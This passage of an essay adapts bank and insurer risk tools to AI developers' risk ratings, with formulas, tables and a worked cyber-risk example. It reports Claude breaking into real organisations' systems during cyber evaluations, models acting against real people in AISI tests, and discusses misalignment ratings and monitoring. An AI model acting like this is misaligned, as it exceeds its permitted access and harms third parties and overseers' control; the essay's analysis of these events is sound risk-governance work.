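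*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a defence of the gap from the Bank for International Settlements, sorts criticisms of the measure into three groups. Critics question whether the gap suits the buffer's purpose, whether it predicts crises well (especially in emerging economies) and whether it can be measured reliably. The paper accepts many of these points but finds the gap a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. Wezel (2019) argues in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, using a sample of EU countries, that the gap isn't always the best indicator for ensuring that buffers cover banks' loan losses.

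These positions are compatible because an indicator can be the best available on average and still fail in a particular country. Good average performance doesn't help that country, which has only one banking system.

A growing number of authorities hold a buffer above zero even when risks seem neither low nor high, according to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024). A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024) explains that they have found it useful to have capital they can release after a sudden shock, including one unrelated to lending. The COVID-19 pandemic was such a shock, and no credit gap could have predicted it. The ECB/ESRB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025) describes early versions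 of this approach in Lithuania and the Czech Republic.

The positive neutral buffer allows for the possibility that the indicator will sometimes miss a danger. Under the original guide, a normal reading meant no buffer. Banks in these countries now hold some extra capital even when the reading is normal, until the authorities have a reason to release it.

### Insurers' own assessments and emerging risks

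European insurers must carry out an own risk and solvency assessment, in which each company itself works out how much capital its particular business needs. Most do this once a year, and again without delay if their risks change significantly. The supervisor can see the result.

In November 2024, the European Union adopted amendments that add more external conditions to this assessment. Insurers will have to consider inflation, interest rates, market levels, their links with other financial companies, and catastrophes such as pandemics. They must apply the changes from 30 January 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2025/2* (2025).

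Supervisors will also be able to ask an insurer to analyse wider dangers to the financial system. These include "herding behaviour", in which many companies buy the same investments and may later try to sell them at the same time. An insurer therefore can't defend a large holding just by pointing out that its competitors own it too, because their ownership is part of the danger. The supervisor can also ask how the insurer's own activities might endanger the system. Small, simple insurers are exempt from these analyses.

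Many insurers also keep an emerging-risk register, a list of dangers too new to price from past claims. An entry for a cyberattack that hits thousands of customers at once, for example, might list the policies that would cover the losses, the early signs to watch for and the date of the next review. The insurer can leave out a probability until it has enough evidence to estimate one, and meanwhile the entry gives it a reason to limit how many of those policies it sells.

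This seems the most useful of the insurance tools for AI developers. A developer could list the risk that an open-weight model matches a closed one in biology as "unknown" on such a register, with an owner and the tests that would settle it. But an entry could stay there for years, because nobody has to act on a risk without a number.

### The symmetric adjustment

Insurers own many shares, so they must hold capital in case share prices fall. The standard charge is 39% of the value of one class of shares and 49% of another, according to the law firm Ashurst. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, a symmetric adjustment raises or lowers this charge depending on how current prices compare with their average over the past 36 months. The method is in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015):

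**adjustment = ½ × [(current index − average index) ÷ average index − 8%]**

The result can't be more than 10 percentage points in either direction, as EIOPA's *Calculation of the equity risk sub-module* sets out. (EIOPA is the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority.) This limit is still current in December 2026. The EU's amendments widen it to 13 points from 30 January 2027. For shares with a 39% standard charge, the formula gives these results:

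| Index compared with its average | Adjustment before the limit | Charge now | Charge from 30 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% above | +16 points | 49% | 52% |
| 20% above | +6 points | 45% | 45% |
| Equal | −4 points | 35% | 35% |
| 20% below | −14 points | 29% | 26% |

An insurer with €100 million of these shares would need €45 million of capital when prices were 20% above average, but only €29 million when they were 20% below. The adjustment is meant to discourage insurers from buying in a boom and from selling in a crash, when forced sales would push prices down further.

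EIOPA publishes the figure monthly in *Symmetric adjustment of the equity capital charge*, and it made extra calculations between March and September 2020 as markets reacted to the pandemic. Deloitte calculates that the wider limit would have reduced the charge by a further three points in March and April of that year.

A mechanical rule can also work poorly where the reason for it doesn't apply. In unit-linked insurance, customers choose the investments and bear the losses. Insurance Sweden, a trade association, argues that applying the adjustment to these policies only makes insurers' finances more volatile, and that the wider limit will make this worse. Its members would benefit from the exemption it wants, but the argument seems sound, since insurers don't decide when these customers buy or sell.

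Both the buffer and the adjustment let outside conditions lower a requirement as well as raise it. But the insurer doesn't choose the index, the formula or the limit, and it can't claim a larger reduction on the grounds that a competitor holds less capital.

### What carries over to AI developers

A bank using the advanced approach would have treated external loss data, such as a large fraud at a rival, as evidence about what could happen to it. AI developers would probably do better to use news about competitors in a similar way than to treat it as a reason to relax. After OpenAI's incident involving Hugging Face, for example, another developer could have asked whether its own models had similar access during training, and whether its monitoring would have noticed sooner.

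The buffer supports a similar conclusion about open-weight models. Their spread can raise the danger for everyone, and a developer that did nothing to cause it still has to prepare for it. But a bank's buffer protects the bank from its customers' defaults, while a developer's filters protect the public only from misuse of that developer's models. Once attackers can switch to an open-weight model, the money spent on filters might do more good if it went to people who repair software or screen DNA orders.

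The comparison is weaker in other ways too.

| | Banks and insurers | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss records | At least five years for a bank's own model, and decades of past crises | A few years of incidents and no catastrophe to calibrate against |
| Supervisor | Approves models and sets the buffer | Mostly none, though Illinois will require outside audits from 2028 |
| Pooled data | Losses with their size, causes and the scale of the business | Young incident-reporting rules and no comparable pool |
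| Unit | Money | Deaths, economic damage, loss of control |

Time alone won't fix the first of these gaps. A five-year record today would begin before ChatGPT existed, and incidents with the chatbots of 2023 are of little use for judging models that can build a working cyberattack. The Committee could test its thresholds on decades of banking crises, many of which followed the same pattern of rapid lending and sudden losses, but a developer has no similar record of AI disasters from which to estimate how short the open-weight lag can become before the danger rises sharply.

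Pooling incident data would help sooner, because a dozen companies see more incidents than one. But the companies would need a measure of exposure to scale the incidents by. For banks, revenue is a rough but usable measure. An AI developer might choose the number of users, the hours its models work unsupervised, or the models' score on a test of dangerous skills, and each would produce a different result.

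The lack of a supervisor is probably the most serious gap. Banks' own models became hard to trust even with supervisors examining them, so there is little reason to expect better from companies that choose their indicators, measure them and decide what they mean. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents to the state, but the state doesn't use those reports to set a level of protection for every developer, the way an authority sets the buffer for banks.

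The unit matters because capital can absorb any kind of loss. An extra €1 billion helps a bank survive fraud, a flood or a wave of unpaid mortgages. An AI developer can't add its safeguards together into one buffer, because strong protection of a model's weights doesn't make up for a filter that fails to block requests about pathogens. Capital can also cover a financial loss after it happens, but it can't undo a pandemic.

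Banking's timetable is also too slow for AI developers. A bank may have 12 months to meet a higher capital buffer, but open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier in cyberattack capability by less than that.

Finally, authorities release the buffer in a crisis so that banks can use it to absorb losses. A developer has no equivalent reason to relax its filters or security during a wave of attacks, because blocking one dangerous request doesn't reduce its ability to block the next.

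## Turning external readings into a risk rating

Bank supervisors decide how outside conditions change the capital a bank must hold, but an AI developer mostly has to write its own rules for how such conditions change its risk rating. It should write them before it sees the next reading, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the rule that gives the rating it wants.

### What each change does to a rating

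For misuse, absolute risk is N × D × p₁ and marginal risk is N × D × (p₁ − p₀). N is the number of capable actors who try each year, and D is the damage per success after defences. p₁ is the average chance of success with the developer's model, and p₀ is the average chance without it.

More hostile activity raises N, which increases both absolute and marginal risk. Better defences lower D, which reduces both. A better open-weight model raises p₀ by more than p₁, because some attackers were already getting stronger help from the developer's model. Absolute risk therefore rises while marginal risk falls.

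The table assumes that the developer's own model and safeguards stay the same.

| External change | Type of risk | Absolute risk | Marginal risk | Safeguards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model catches up in cyberattack | Cyberattack | Up | Down | Keep filters, prepare sooner for the next model |
| Open-weight model catches up in biology, as shown by laboratory trials | Biological attack | Up | Down | Keep filters, prepare sooner for the next model |
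| Open-weight model overtakes the developer's | Theft of weights | Down | Down | Security for that model alone may ease |
| Rival releases a weakly guarded model | Accidents, loss of control | Up | About the same | No relaxation |
| Credible report of a capable hostile actor | Misuse, theft of weights | Up | Up | Stronger against that kind of actor |
| Quiet quarter | Misuse, theft of weights | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | No change |
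| Government repeals or delays a rule that binds rivals | Misuse | Up if rivals relax | Down if attackers switch to rivals | No relaxation |
| Users install software fixes faster | Cyberattack | Down | Down | May ease once someone has measured the effect |
| More suppliers screen DNA orders | Biological attack | Down, mainly for unskilled actors | Down | Little change while gaps remain |

A developer should keep a separate rating for each type of risk. A single overall rating could fall because of better patching while the danger from biological misuse grew.

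### Weighing exposure against resilience

The table gives directions but not sizes, so it can't settle a case in which one indicator improves and another gets worse. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI deals with such cases through four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people use the model, including the law and the oversight that apply there.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a hostile group, a careless user or a fault in the model itself.
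- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do to make the harm possible. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the model after modifying it.
- **Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

The first three factors determine the exposure that a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can safely absorb. Tse and colleagues place the threshold at the point where exposure exceeds resilience. An unchanged model could therefore go from acceptable to unacceptable if hospitals became slower to patch their software.

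The result puts a model in the green, yellow or red zone. A developer can publish the weights of a green model, but should restrict a yellow one or release it in stages, and should suspend the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, nobody can recall them, so only outside defences can reduce the harm.

The framework assesses capability parity separately, by comparing a release with the best closed models. If the release exceeds them, the framework calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. It calls for standard tests and shared safety guidance for a release at parity, and lighter checks for one well below the frontier. Because this baseline moves, a model well below the frontier in 2027 might get lighter checks despite being more dangerous than the best model of 2025. Tse and colleagues partly address this problem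 by telling developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend means the release threshold should change.

The framework provides no formula for combining the four dimensions. It recommends a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each, which makes sense because the dimensions affect one another. A modest capability may be harmless on a monitored service but dangerous once many unknown people can modify the model, so a fixed capability limit would be too strict for one setting or too lax for the other.

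But without a formula, two reviewers can agree on every input and still disagree about the result. Suppose both give a model 4 out of 5 for deployment environment, 3 for threat source and 4 for capability, and give society's resilience a 3. One reviewer averages the first three scores, gets 3.7 and concludes that exposure exceeds resilience. The other reasons that an attack needs all three conditions, so she takes the lowest score, 3, and concludes that exposure doesn't exceed resilience. The framework allows either method, so a company could choose the one that lets it release the model.

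*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar problem with the risk that humanity loses control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could verify. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. A developer that has to use judgment can at least publish its inputs, explain how it combined them and state what would have changed the rating.

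### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has published two reports that rate the risk from the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff can use. The first, the *Risk Report* of February 2026, discusses two measures for each threat. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

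This absolute measure assumes that every developer uses Anthropic's filters, which is useful because the company can't improve its result by pointing to a careless rival. But it doesn't measure the total harm that people face. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the danger from cyberattacks rose, but the absolute measure would not have changed, and Anthropic's marginal risk may even have fallen. A developer that used only these two measures could miss the increase, so it should also estimate the actual total.

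The report's summary table gives only one label for each threat. For example, it lists the risk from automated research as "very low" but doesn't specify whether the label describes absolute or marginal risk. Showing both ratings side by side would prevent readers from mistaking a small marginal risk for a safe situation.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. A misaligned model here means one that acts on aims its developer would reject. The change began with an accident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, after which Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber evaluations. It found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July.

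The evaluations' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case, in transcripts that the first search had missed. In a separate incident, OpenAI and Anthropic models acted against real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AISI. AISI called this "a shift in the risk landscape" and changed its testing rules, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

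In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the higher rating to greater uncertainty after these disclosures. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report's detailed argument still supported a very low risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less sure of the argument. This is a good use of outside news, because a rival's accident led the company to check its own records and the findings changed the rating.

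Outside reviewers broadly accepted the new rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

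METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found in February that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that this risk was low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

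The August report doesn't rate cyberattack risk separately, even though incidents in cyber evaluations led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating. Anthropic may not consider cyberattacks catastrophic enough to need a separate rating. But outsiders have measured open-weight parity best for cyberattack, so Anthropic has no matching rating to change in response to the most useful external indicator.

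### Rules for raising and lowering

OpenAI's response to its own incidents in August 2026 shows how a company can act on a suspicion and then wait for evidence before relaxing its precautions. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

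OpenAI's statement on pacing development, published eleven days later, describes the same approach to security. Right after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored limited code execution, but checked each project before letting it resume. OpenAI also wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended before it went ahead with the large training run it had put on hold. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

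Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety. The company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. Both triggers it named concerned its own models, but a developer could also use external readings as triggers.

The reason for treating good and bad news differently is that the two possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose that a quarter of unnecessary precautions costs $2 million, and a quarter without necessary ones causes $20 million of harm. If q is the chance that the risk is high, precautions are worthwhile when:

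**q × $20 million > (1 − q) × $2 million**

This is true whenever q is above about 9%, so the developer should raise the rating on a fairly weak warning and lower it only when it is at least 91% confident that the danger has passed. If the harm could be catastrophic, the developer should act on an even smaller chance of danger. Banking's countercyclical buffer has the opposite timing, since increases are announced in advance and cuts take effect immediately.

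A single risk manager should be able to raise a rating. Lowering it should require more senior approval and preferably an outside review, because the company gains commercially from a lower rating. Anthropic's policy already has a similar rule that requires its board to approve a decision in which marginal risk plays a major role.

Readings also fluctuate, so the risk score at which a developer relaxes its safeguards needs to be lower than the score at which it tightens them. On a scale from 0 to 100, it might tighten them above 60 and relax them only below 40. For the open-weight lag, where a smaller number is worse, it might raise the rating when the lag falls below six months and lower it only when the lag exceeds nine. If the rating started low, successive readings of 5.8, 6.2, 5.7 and 6.3 months would change it four times under a single six-month threshold. With two thresholds, the rating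 would rise at the first reading and not change again.

The developer should also keep one baseline fixed in the past to guard against risk creep. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's current policy compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Every rating needs a review date, because it can quickly go out of date. On 14 August, Anthropic published its report covering models as of 15 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the same day. Anthropic expects to publish a report every three to six months, so a developer on that schedule also needs events that trigger an earlier review. Tse and colleagues suggest retesting after any material change in a model's training, tools or form of release. A developer could also review its rating when a strong open-weight model is released.

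The review should cover old assumptions as well as new readings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon filters had been missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The February rating for biological weapons was therefore based on more protection than existed.

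### A worked example for December 2026

A hypothetical developer sells access to a closed model with strong hacking skills. The developer rates the risk from one kind of cyberattack by expected harm per year: very low is under $5 million, low is $5 million to $50 million, moderate is $50 million to $100 million, and high is above $100 million. The rating goes up as soon as the estimate crosses a boundary. It goes down only if the estimate is at least 20% below the boundary at two successive reviews.

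In September, the developer estimated that 200 capable actors tried this attack each year. All of them tried its model first, and its filters stopped nine in ten. Those who got through succeeded 2% of the time, while the rest switched to the best open-weight model and succeeded 1% of the time.

**average chance of success = 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.1%**

**absolute risk = 200 × 1.1% × $50 million × 0.8 = $88 million**

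**marginal risk = 200 × (1.1% − 1%) × $50 million × 0.8 = $8 million**

Each success would cause $50 million of damage without defences, and patching prevented 20% of that. The developer estimated that actors using only 2023 AI would succeed 0.5% of the time. With the same number of actors and the same defences, annual risk was therefore $48 million higher than in 2023. The September ratings were moderate for absolute risk and low for marginal risk.

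By December, four things have changed.

A new open-weight model trails the frontier in cyberattack capability by four months at release, down from six for the previous best. The developer can't tell from the lag alone how much this helps attackers, so it tests the model on the dangerous tasks and estimates a success rate of 1.4%. The average chance of success rises to 1.46%. Absolute risk rises to $116.8 million, but marginal risk falls to $4.8 million.

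**No new threat reports arrive.** In a drill, the developer's monitoring team caught only one in twenty staff who posed as attackers, and it can't detect anyone using a downloaded model. As in the earlier detection example, a lack of reports at this detection rate is very little evidence about the number of actors, so the developer keeps its estimate of 200.

A law would have required rivals to test their models for dangerous hacking skills before release from January, but legislators have delayed it by a year. The developer had never counted the law as a defence because it was not yet in force, so the current safety rating stays the same. However, the developer removes the law's expected benefit from its 2027 forecast and, in a separate entry, lowers its compliance risk.

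**Patching has improved.** Software makers now seem to fix 75% of the flaws that defenders find, up from 50%. Defenders still find half of the flaws that attackers would use, and 80% of users install fixes in time, so the share of damage stopped would rise from 20% to 30%. The developer can confirm the improvement for only half of the affected software, so it counts only 25% of the damage as stopped.

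| Step | Absolute risk | Marginal risk | Rise since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September estimate | $88.0 million | $8.0 million | $48.0 million |
| Shorter lag | $116.8 million | $4.8 million | $76.8 million |
| Quiet quarter | $116.8 million | $4.8 million | $76.8 million |
| Delayed law | $116.8 million | $4.8 million | $76.8 million |
| Better patching | $109.5 million | $4.5 million | $72.0 million |
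| **December rating** | **High (was moderate)** | **Low (unchanged)** | **Up by half** |

Absolute risk rises to high immediately. Marginal risk is now below the $5 million boundary, but its rating stays at low because the rule requires $4 million or less at two reviews before a rating is lowered. Even with full credit for patching, absolute risk would be $102.2 million, which is still high. Patching would have to stop about 40% of the damage to return absolute risk to its September level.

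The number of actors is the least certain input. If it were 150, absolute risk would have risen from $66 million to about $82 million, and the rating would have been moderate both before and after. The increase would be 24% with either number of actors. The developer should therefore publish the change and the range along with the label. It should still choose "high", because it doesn't need certainty to raise a rating.

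Marginal risk is low largely because the developer's filters work, so the developer could mistake the low marginal rating for a reason to drop them. Without the filters, all 200 actors could use the developer's model and succeed 2% of the time, and absolute risk would rise by $40.5 million, to $150 million.

Even perfect filters would prevent only another $4.5 million of harm, while raising the share of damage that patching stops by five percentage points would prevent $7.3 million. The developer keeps its filters, pays for more repairs to widely used software, and starts preparing safeguards for its next model. It leaves its biological rating unchanged because none of the four readings concerned biology. It sets the next review for 1 March 2027, or earlier if a stronger open-weight model appears.

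### Would every rating end up high?

If ratings are easy to raise but hard to lower, they may all end up at the top, and people may ignore them. Suppose false alarms raise a rating in 10% of quarters. A rating that could never come down would then have a 72% chance of being wrongly raised within three years (1 − 0.9¹²). Executives who saw high ratings on most of their risks couldn't tell from the ratings which needed attention first.

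Anthropic's misalignment rating only rose during 2026. In February, when the company called this threat sabotage, the rating was "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still rated the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. The rating rose to low in August. The models became much more capable over those months, so the higher ratings may have been accurate.

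Ratings need a practical way to come back down after a false alarm. If an average of ten normal quarters passes before each false alarm, and a review corrects it after two quarters, the rating is wrongly high about 17% of the time. Every increase should therefore come with a list of the evidence that would reverse it. OpenAI's two-week pause is an encouraging example, because the company restarted work as projects met the new requirements.

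Mowshowitz defends this kind of flexibility, arguing that a company that could never loosen its rules could not risk making them strict, but wants a much higher bar for loosening than companies now apply, especially when a decision is pending. A developer should not lower a rating in the same week that doing so would let it launch a product.

Staff may hesitate to raise a rating if they know it will be difficult to lower again. Anthropic's old promise to pause had a similar effect, since it gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Automatic triggers help because they raise the rating without anyone having to propose it. It is also easier to act on a weak warning if the increase is provisional and someone has to confirm or cancel it after 90 days.

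Some ratings will stay high even with good rules. Nobody can withdraw a capable open-weight model, so the absolute risk of cyberattack may come down only as defences improve, which could take years. Lowering the rating to keep people's attention would be misleading. The developer can instead show the trend and the marginal risk beside the rating. People are more likely to ignore a high rating if it requires no action, so the developer can also attach a specific duty to each level, such as paying for software repairs while the rating is high.
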